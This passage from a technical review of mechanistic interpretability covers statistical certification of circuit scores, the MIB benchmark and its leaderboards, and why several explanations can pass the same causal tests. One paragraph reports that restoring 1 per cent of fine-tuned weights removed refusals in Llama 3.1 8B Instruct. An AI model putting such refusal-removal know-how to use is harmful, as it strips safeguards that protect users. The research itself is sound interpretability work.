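Suppose a head has a true average effect of 0.11, the threshold is 0.10, and the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.30. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.03, and the head's measured average falls below the threshold in about 37 per cent of samples. Two researchers who each draw 100 prompts will disagree about this head almost half the time, even if their methods are otherwise identical. With 10,000 prompts, the measured average would fall below the threshold in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples.

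More data doesn't remove every kind of instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds. The circuit may change with a new batch of similar prompts or when someone rephrases the prompts, and a circuit that is faithful on average may score very badly on individual prompts. Their discovery method substantially reduces the first kind. They attribute the second to the model, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. They consider the third largely harmless, since the worst scores often come from how the metric is defined.

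If they are right about templates, a researcher who uses 10,000 prompts from one template gets a precise answer about that template only. The team also suggests that language models may be inherently hard to steer, because nobody can list every way of phrasing a task. That conclusion is less secure, because steering only needs a state that shifts the behaviour under many phrasings, and such a state could exist even if the circuits differ.

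A discovered circuit may also contain components that contribute nothing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a condition called minimality, drawn from Shi and colleagues' hypothesis tests for circuits. A circuit is minimal if removing any one component makes it a worse match for the full model.

Removing even an irrelevant head will usually change the score slightly, so researchers need to know how large a change to expect by chance. They can add a random outside head to the circuit, remove it again, record the change, and repeat this with many other heads. A component passes if removing it does more damage than removing almost any of the random heads. A component that fails may be irrelevant, or it may have a backup in the circuit, like the two states in the OR gate described earlier.

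### How many runs are enough?

Asiaee's statistical method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, applies to any score between 0 and 1 that a study averages over declared inputs and interventions. In the simplest case, the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance and draws them independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average then lies within ε of the true mean, where

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), or equivalently n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

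For a margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so n = ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, which rounds up to 738 runs.

This is enough for one head chosen in advance. Scanning all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small produces 144 intervals, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about seven will be wrong. Luck is also likely to explain part of the best-scoring head's lead. If no head had any effect and each estimate had a standard error of 0.02, the largest of the 144 estimates would typically be about 0.05.

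The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 144 heads, δ becomes 0.05/144, and n = ln(5,760)/0.005 = 1,731.7, or 1,732 runs per head. All 144 intervals are then correct together with at least 95 per cent confidence, so the researcher can safely pick the best head. Each head needs only 2.3 times as many runs as it would if tested alone, but the whole scan takes 249,408 runs. The researcher can use fewer runs by scanning with a few per head, choosing the best head, and testing only that one on 738 new prompts.

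The formula assumes independent runs. If a study uses 1,000 prompts from ten templates and the score depends mainly on the template, it has closer to ten independent observations than 1,000. The interval may be valid for those ten templates but far too narrow for other ways of phrasing the task.

### Checking the results along the way

Researchers rarely decide the number of runs in advance. They look at the results after 100 runs, then after 200, and may stop when the score clears a threshold. Each look gives the score another opportunity to clear the threshold by chance, so the ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid.

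Asiaee's first solution divides δ among all possible stopping points. After n runs, the permitted error is δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), so the total never exceeds δ, however long the experiment continues. The researcher can then check after every run and stop at any time. However, the interval is wider, so a margin of 0.05 takes 4,172 runs instead of 738.

A second method needs far fewer runs when the scores vary little. It assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value m of the true mean. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent. The method rules out every m whose gambler has reached 20 units.

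If every score were 0.97, someone betting against a mean of 0.90 could multiply their money by up to 1 + 0.5 × (0.97 − 0.90) = 1.035 per run under Asiaee's limit on bets. At that rate, they would reach 20 units after 88 runs. The first method needs many more runs because its margin is as wide for these identical scores as it would be for scores that jumped between 0 and 1.

Asiaee tested both methods in 500 simulated evaluations, checking the interval every 10 runs and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The betting method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true mean 96.6 per cent of the time, and the first method's intervals always did.

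The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same data. When Asiaee swapped half of the remaining neurons between images, merging neurons with learned maps gave 3.3 percentage points less disagreement with the full network than keeping neurons at random. The first method's margin was 6.7 points, too wide to establish a difference, but the betting method's margin was 1.6 points, narrow enough to establish one. Researchers should choose the method before seeing the data, because choosing it afterwards is another form of selection.

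### Looking for failures without biasing the score

A researcher who has found one failure may want to test more interventions like it, but this would make the explanation look worse than it is under the original distribution. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each run by

w = Π(I) / q(I)

where Π(I) is the declared probability of intervention I and q(I) is the probability with which the researcher actually chose it.

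Suppose an explanation always fails on one type of intervention and no others, and that type makes up 10 per cent of the declared distribution. If the researcher raises the type's share of the sample to 37 per cent, the unweighted failure rate will be about 37 per cent. Weighting each failure by 0.10/0.37 = 0.27 brings the estimate back to 10 per cent. To keep any weight from growing too large, the researcher still draws a fixed share of interventions from the declared distribution.

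The reweighting removes the bias, but it did not save runs in Asiaee's experiments. Showing that a reduced network's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary random sampling and 118 with sampling that focused on past failures. Showing that another network's fidelity was above 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 runs, respectively. Asiaee describes the focused method as competitive for finding failures because it did better in three of five matched trials, but five trials are too few to establish that.

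### What the 13-head circuit's score means

None of Asiaee's 12 reduced digit networks reached a fidelity of 0.90 when half of the neurons were swapped, but several did when one in ten was swapped. At the lower swap rate, the betting method took 249 runs to certify even the network whose 256 remaining neurons had been chosen at random.

Asiaee also applied the method to the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, where he restored sets of heads and measured recovery with the clipped ratio described earlier.

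| Heads restored | Mean recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, betting method | Runs to certify 0.90, first method | Runs to certify 0.95, betting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | More than 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | More than 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

Adding ten heads to the first three raises recovery by less than one percentage point. Asiaee suggests that returns diminish once the circuit includes the core name mover heads. The other heads may still be important to the model, though. The name movers' clean outputs already reflect the earlier heads' work, so restoring those heads as well can add little, as with the late neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

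Clipping may hide further differences between circuits. If restoring three heads overshoots the clean logit difference on some prompts, those prompts score 1, so a better circuit can't score higher on them. The paper also reports no results for random sets of heads on this task, so readers can't tell how much recovery three other late heads would have produced.

A score that is nearly the same for 3 heads as for 13 is a poor measure of whether a circuit is complete. Disrupting the earlier heads in a clean run would test whether the model depends on them, although backup heads could hide some of the effect.

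Asiaee acknowledges that his method estimates a score precisely without showing that the score captures the mechanism. After 2,000 runs, the betting method's margin on these recovery scores is about 0.005. More runs would reduce it but not show whether the model needs the other ten heads.

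## How do the techniques compare on shared tasks?

Most scores for circuits and features so far come from studies that each chose their own prompts, replacement values and metric, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better technique or an easier test. A shared benchmark fixes these choices in advance. Researchers submit a location or feature found by any technique, and the same software intervenes on the model and scores the result. This is the most direct way to standardise the evidence, but any bias in the benchmark affects the whole ranking.

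### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has two tracks. Methods must find circuits in one track and the state that carries a named variable in the other. Both tracks use four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit track adds a fifth model with a planted circuit.

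In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a public competition that used the benchmark. They tested a model on a task only if the model got at least 75 per cent of the answers right. They also scored submissions on private test data, which for IOI contains names and objects that are absent from the public data. Scoring on private data makes it harder to win by trying many variants and keeping one that did well by chance.

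For the circuit track, researchers submit a ranking of the model's components or connections. The software builds circuits of different sizes from the top of the ranking, from 0.1 per cent of the network up to half of it. It gives everything outside the circuit the value it would take on a counterfactual prompt, which calls for a different answer, and computes

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

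where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component has its counterfactual value. This is a sufficiency score with the fully ablated baseline subtracted. Two numbers summarise faithfulness across all sizes. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises circuits that do better than the full model as well as those that do worse, and 0 is best.

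Patching every component separately takes one run per component. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the metric. A version with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Mask-learning methods train a number for each component that determines how much of its normal value to keep. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask-learning methods were the best at finding circuits. Here are some of the attribution results that Arad and colleagues list:

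| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, IOI (CMD) | Gemma-2, easy ARC (CMD) | Llama 3.1, hard ARC (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
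| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On IOI, several methods score so close to 0 that their results are hard to tell apart. The methods differ more on the harder science questions, where the one that scored best on the planted circuit does worse than every other method except the random ranking.

Three teams entered the circuit track of the competition. One averaged the scores of several attribution methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's IOI task, up from 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the prompts. This gave very good CMD scores on most tasks, but on Llama's multiple-choice questions it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method depends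 on the metric.

### A record score from circuits that overshoot

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their mask-learning method took over first place on MIB's official circuit leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. A single ranking of components therefore works for circuits of every size.

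Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full models did. As with the IOI scores above 100 per cent, the circuits leave out parts of the model that make the right answer less likely.

CMD is always at least the distance between CPR and 1, because deviations above and below 1 can cancel in CPR but not in CMD. The circuits with a CPR of 5.6 must therefore have an average CMD of at least 4.6, while random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7. The high-CPR circuits may be very good at identifying components that support the right answer, but they reproduce the model's behavior poorly.

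The same inequality shows that a technique's two scores can come from different circuits. On Gemma-2's IOI task, integrated gradients over inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, and no single series of circuits could produce both scores. This is probably because the CPR circuits favour components with positive effects, while the CMD circuits include components with strong effects of either sign.

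Arora and colleagues point out the overshooting problem and also note that both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with up to a tenth of the network determine only about a tenth of the score. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the network to all of it. They propose a different metric, compactness, which counts how often the right answer still wins and gives small circuits more weight.

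In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report that one untuned run of their own method beat the released Matryoshka circuits on CMD, using MIB's public test data. It also beat them on necessity and specificity, which MIB's circuit scores leave out. Their method tests sets of attention heads while holding some later heads at their normal values, so that backups can't compensate. In GPT-2 Small, disrupting the name movers alone had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads. Averaged over tests that held other heads fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backup heads.

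A third method, from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), had the best CMD on three of the five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. The paper took its rival scores from the original MIB paper, so it doesn't compare the method with the other 2026 entries. Mask learning is still a strong approach, but a CPR of 5.6 doesn't show that it gives the best explanations.

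### Finding a named variable

In the second track, researchers submit a rule for turning activations into features and a list of the features that carry a variable. The software swaps those features between two prompts and measures interchange accuracy. Suppose the right answer to one multiple-choice question is option D, and a second question labels its options W, X, Y and Z, with X correct. After the swap, the model should answer B on the first question if the features carry the position of the right answer, or X if they carry its letter.

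The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Technique | Answer's letter | Answer's position | City's continent | City's country | Carrying the one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over standard dimensions | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
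| Mask over SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole state | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |
| Non-linear features (2025 entry) | 95 (100) | 81 (94) | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | not entered |

Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from labelled swaps, beat masks over standard dimensions in 13 of 14 layer averages across the three models tested. Masks over autoencoder features and masks over standard dimensions both learn from labels, so they differ only in their units. The autoencoder masks had lower layer averages in all 12 comparisons, but at the best layer they were ahead in three, by one point each time. This supports Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that these autoencoders did not provide better units than the standard dimensions.

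The only team that entered this track of the competition submitted the non-linear features, which extend distributed alignment search with a small network during training. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as an overly flexible probe can. A simpler version without the network did equally well on the three city variables, so the network did not raise those scores. But the simpler version is also non-linear, and neither entry included a control that rules out the method learning the variable itself.

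Some columns are poor measures of how well a technique isolates a variable. Copying the whole state at the best layer gives the predicted letter every time, so no technique can score higher in those columns. The multiple-choice task also has only about 100 training examples and 50 private test examples, and an accuracy of 80 per cent on 50 independent examples has a standard error of nearly 6 points. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) follows MIB in reporting results from a single random seed. Three repeats at one site varied by only 0.9 points, but this measures variation from training, not from the choice of test questions.

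### Editing facts, steering text and grading dictionaries

The columns about cities come from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that MIB incorporated. It tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. Copying the whole state should fail on pairs where another attribute must stay the same, because it replaces that attribute too. The 2025 entry raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent, so the original results understate what is achievable.

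A combined score can hide which half of this test a technique passes. *PLOT* (2026) argues that earlier evaluations, including MIB, mix pairs where the output should change with pairs where it should stay the same, so an edit that does nothing can score well. *PLOT* tests the two kinds of pairs separately, but most of its main results are still averages of the two scores.

*AxBench* (2025) tests concept detection and steering in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For steering, a language model scores the generated text on whether it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, simple methods such as the difference between average activations did best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. A later paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025),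 found that choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made autoencoders competitive with supervised methods. The poor steering result in *AxBench* was therefore partly due to how researchers selected the features.

*SAEBench* (2025) compares more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, which cover reconstruction, feature descriptions, concept separation and practical uses. Autoencoders with better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably do better on the practical measures. Researchers should read such scores alongside the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random autoencoders came close to trained ones on several similar tests.

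### Networks with planted mechanisms

Researchers usually have no known correct circuit for an ordinary trained model against which to check a technique's results. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, provides one by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which components carry out each step. Miller and colleagues compared zero ablation with resampling in a tiny Tracr transformer and found that, even there, the "true" circuit can depend on the kind of ablation.

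Compiled networks store separate variables in separate dimensions, while trained networks often mix them, so a technique might do well on compiled networks and fail on trained ones. InterpBench (2024) reduces this difference by training a network to contain a known circuit. The training loss falls when swaps inside the circuit have the predicted effects and rises when components outside the circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more natural, but the network may still be unusually easy to explain with swaps because it was trained using them.

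MIB uses an InterpBench network as its fifth model and scores rankings by AUROC, the probability that a ranking puts a random connection from the circuit above a random connection outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, but the one MIB tested scored 0.44, so a gap of a few hundredths between two rankings may be due to chance.

Results on the planted circuit do not predict results on trained models well. Attribution patching with averages scored 0.78 on the planted circuit, above integrated gradients over inputs at 0.71, but had a worse CMD in 10 of the 11 combinations of trained model and task. This may be because the planted network is unrepresentative, or because the two scores measure different things. CMD always uses counterfactual values for the ablated components, which favours techniques that also used them to estimate effects. A planted circuit can show that a technique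 misses connections that are definitely there, but a good score on one is weaker evidence that the technique works on other networks.

### Do supervised methods gain from training on the score?

Distributed alignment search optimises the result that MIB scores, so it has an advantage, even on new test prompts, over techniques that don't optimise that result.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures this advantage by comparing learned directions with a copy of the whole state, which requires no training. Copying only the learned part often moves the output further than copying everything. For example, suppose a metric is 3a − 2b, and both a and b are higher by 1 in the donor run. Copying both raises the metric by 1, while copying only a raises it by 3 because b doesn't change and so doesn't lower the metric by 2.

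More generally, let w be the gradient of the metric and Δ the difference between the two states. To a first approximation, copying a direction d of length 1 changes the metric by (w·d)(d·Δ), and copying the whole state changes it by w·Δ. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

(‖w‖‖Δ‖ + w·Δ) / 2

In the example, the effect is 3.05, about three times that of the whole state. Training that rewards a larger effect will favor such a direction, whether or not the direction isolates the variable better.

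In one experiment, a direction learned just before the output of Qwen2.5 0.5B moved the model's judgement of a film review 2.98 times as far as the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from maximising the effect to matching the whole state's effect. Across fourteen models, the learned effect at the same point fell close to the whole state's, so most of the excess came from the objective.

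They found the same pattern in CausalGym (2024), a benchmark with 29 language tasks. Distributed alignment search scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as copying the whole state, depending on the model's size. They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the two prompts, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected the error, probes and differences between averages rose to near the whole state's score, while distributed alignment search stayed above it.

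MIB mostly counts correct outputs instead of measuring how far the output moves, which hides only some of the excess of a learned direction's effect over the whole state's. In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 sites, and significantly higher accuracy at 8,800 of those. Just before the output, its median accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 per model, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for copying the whole state. Copying the whole state there gives the model's normal accuracy on the donor prompts, so intervening on the learned direction often made the model more accurate than it normally is.

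We can't tell from these results how much of the supervised methods' lead on MIB is inflated. Many of MIB's pairs require one variable to change while another stays fixed. Copying the whole state is supposed to fail on those pairs, so a method that isolates the right variable should beat it. A fairer test would also train the directions with an objective that doesn't reward larger effects, then compare them on the pairs where the whole state is a valid reference.

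### Who chooses the variables and the tasks?

MIB scores techniques on finding the variables its designers expect a model to have. For addition, the variable is the 1 that people carry when they add by hand. Every technique, including copying the whole state, averaged between 29 and 33 per cent on this variable in Gemma-2. The techniques may all have missed it, or Gemma-2 may add some other way, in which case MIB would give no credit to a technique that found the model's actual method.

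MIB also names the variables in advance, so it doesn't test one of the main uses of a sparse autoencoder, which is finding variables that nobody thought to look for. Its results are good evidence that someone with labelled examples of a known variable should try a supervised method first, but much weaker evidence about which technique is best for exploring a model.

MIB's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and all four of its main tasks have short, known answers. Refusal and deception, by contrast, can unfold over many sentences, with no single right token to compare with a wrong one. Rankings can also change between closely related uses. On *AxBench*, methods based on activations were best at detecting concepts, while prompting was best at steering. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that runs many circuit methods through one interface, reports that circuits that recover behaviour better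 are not always more useful in applications.

Some evidence suggests that a technique can work on both kinds of task. Arora and colleagues adapted their method to find which weight changes from fine-tuning make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse requests. Restoring 1 per cent of the weights to their pre-fine-tuning values removed refusals while maintaining the model's other capabilities. However, they had to replace the benchmark's objective with reinforcement learning on a judge's refusal scores, and they searched over weights instead of activations. The experiment shows that the method can be adapted to open-ended behaviour, but not that a higher MIB score would have predicted its success.

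## Can a standard stay neutral about what the internals are?

Two researchers who explore a model without a list of variables like MIB's may arrive at different explanations that pass the same causal tests. Preferring one then requires an assumption about how networks store information, and a standard that endorses that preference is no longer neutral. This is the hardest objection to a method-neutral standard, and experiments on small networks show that different explanations often pass the same tests.

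### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations and check each one.

In one search, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and then for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each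 algorithm.

A toy network shows how one circuit can have several readings. It has inputs a and b and two hidden neurons, n1 = a + b and n2 = ReLU(a + b − 0.5). Its output is 3n1 − 4n2, and anything below 0.5 counts as 0.

| Inputs | n1 | n2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One researcher says n1 computes OR, because it exceeds 0 whenever either input is 1, and n2 computes AND, because it exceeds 1 only when both inputs are 1. Another says n1 computes AND, because it reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and n2 computes OR. Both readings fit every ordinary run, and in both the network outputs 1 when OR is true and AND is false.

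An interchange intervention can distinguish the two researchers' hypotheses. If the experimenter runs the model on the inputs 0 and 1 but copies in n1 from the run on 0 and 0, the output is −2, which counts as 0. The first researcher predicted this, because OR has become false. The second predicted that the output would stay at 1, because AND was false in both runs.

The 159 placements are therefore better evidence for the objection than the 45,543 readings, because Méloux and colleagues tested the placements with swaps but checked the readings only against activations on ordinary XOR data. Even 159 overstates the conflict, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. If one layer copies a value from the layer before, the value is in both places, so both explanations can be correct. However, two different algorithms passed every swap, and those explanations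 do conflict.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Under 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

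Nobody can run such a search on a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

### Flexible mappings

The searches above looked for variables in groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for them along learned directions instead, which makes its mapping from activations to variables linear. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, also permits non-linear mappings, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without the restriction. They proved that a perfect mapping exists between any network and any algorithm if five conditions hold:

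1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

"Perfect" here covers swaps that insert values from runs on other inputs. The algorithm and the network both solve the task, so the theorem is about different ways of computing the same outputs.

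The second condition is the important one. In the network described earlier that adds four numbers, u holds the sum of the first two and v the sum of the last two. Under a rival explanation, the network adds the first and third numbers to get r, and the second and fourth to get s. The inputs 3, 4, 5, 2 and 7, 0, 7, 0 both give u = 7 and v = 7, so the activations at this layer are identical in the two runs. If an experimenter copies in r = 2 from a run on 1, 1, 1, 1, the output under the rival explanation should be 2 + 6 = 8 for the first input and 2 + 0 = 2 for the second. But any mapping must produce the same output for both, since their activations are the same, so the rival explanation is wrong.

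It fails because the layer has discarded the individual numbers. If the layer still held them, even in a form that later layers don't use, a flexible enough mapping could compute the rival's prediction from them and set u and v to produce it. Language models may discard very little. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct.

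The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can be learned on the IOI task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained a reversible neural network as the mapping, which converts activations into new coordinates and back without losing information.

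Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear mapping aligned the algorithm with models of every size. It reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping had almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training, though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With linear mappings, accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

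A model with random weights can't do the task, so the mapping must have learned it. A check from earlier in this report would expose this case. If the experimenter copies a state from a prompt into a run on the same prompt, the activations don't change, so the random model still gives its usual wrong answer. The check would not expose a wrong algorithm aligned with a model that solves the task, which is the case the theorem covers.

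Mapping a model onto any algorithm was also harder in practice than in theory. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a mapping network that was too small.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for units. If training found the model's own features, a larger dictionary should contain every feature in a smaller one, plus some rarer ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

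A feature in the larger dictionary counted as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. Adding novel features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction of the activations. Adding the other features tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. One novel feature responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3.

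In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu put the share of features missing from the smaller dictionary at about a third. For the two smallest dictionaries, Leask and colleagues count 657 of 1,536 features (43 per cent) as missing. The share depends on the threshold, which they chose after exploring the data. For Gemma-2-2B, they used 0.4 instead of 0.7.

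Missing features show only that the smaller dictionary is incomplete. A more awkward problem is that features in large dictionaries are often combinations of others. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only a single feature, so the penalty on active features favours it. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

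Some interventions are the same in both dictionaries. If the directions for "blue square" and "red square" are each the sum of a color direction and the "square" direction, then replacing "blue square" with "red square" changes the activations in exactly the same way as replacing "blue" with "red". The resulting output therefore can't show which dictionary is right. Ablating "blue square" has a different effect from ablating "blue", because it also removes the shape. Both effects are real, but neither establishes which dictionary the model itself uses.

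### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Two peer-reviewed studies gave different accounts of how small networks compute a group operation. Researchers trained the networks on the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network had to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the answer from the product. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the network works with sets of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place. In their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel if the answer belongs to its set. Otherwise the neuron becomes active and favours answers outside the set.

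In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices shuffle a small, fixed collection of vectors, and the network has a neuron for each pair of vectors. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both the matrix pattern and the set pattern. Both earlier studies had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to give the answer.

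The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another kind of the same size. The smallest collection of vectors has 5 members for the first kind and 10 for the second, so the full computation needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. They used the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculated a limit on how far the real one could differ from it. If the idealised network favours the right answer by more than this limit, the real network must be right too. A good explanation guarantees high accuracy in less time than it takes to run every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of that time. The set account guaranteed nothing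 for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

Causal interventions had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had used a series of them to support the set account. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where that account could not be true, the results still favored it.

Lan and colleagues cite this dispute as a reason to audit interpretability research, and say the third study reconciled two contradictory conclusions. But Wu and colleagues claim only a step towards unification, and their explanation fits about half of the networks. The case is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears, because the two accounts turned out to be incomplete descriptions of the same neurons. It shows most clearly that an explanation can pass causal tests that it would have passed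 even if it were false.

### Equivalence classes

When evidence rules out some explanations but not all, statisticians call the set it can't tell apart an equivalence class. A quantity is identified if every explanation in the class gives it the same value. Researchers can therefore answer some questions exactly even if they can't narrow the class to a single explanation.

Suppose a text has a sentiment s and a topic score t, and a technique recovers two numbers from a model's activations:

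c₁ = 2s + t + 1

c₂ = s − t

Neither c₁ nor c₂ is sentiment (s) or topic (t). But s = (c₁ + c₂ − 1)/3, so a linear classifier can use the two numbers to separate positive texts from negative ones as well as if it had s itself. Raising c₁ by 3 to steer sentiment also changes the topic, because it raises both s and t by 1.

Joshi and colleagues propose that different uses therefore need different strengths of identification:

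| Use | What the evidence may leave open |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | The variables may be mixed together, as in c₁ and c₂ |
| Steering | Related variables may be mixed with each other, but not with unrelated ones |
| Editing a single fact | Only the order and scale of the variables |

This is a proposed minimum for each use. Joshi and colleagues leave open which classes are enough in practice. The minimum also depends on what other data the researcher has. For example, a researcher with texts labelled for both sentiment and topic could work out that raising c₁ by 2 and c₂ by 1 changes only sentiment, because the labels rule out explanations that the activations alone could not.

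The data can also be too uniform to separate two variables. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways. It recovers each concept that varies, up to order and scale, if the method's assumptions hold. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder can't separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them.

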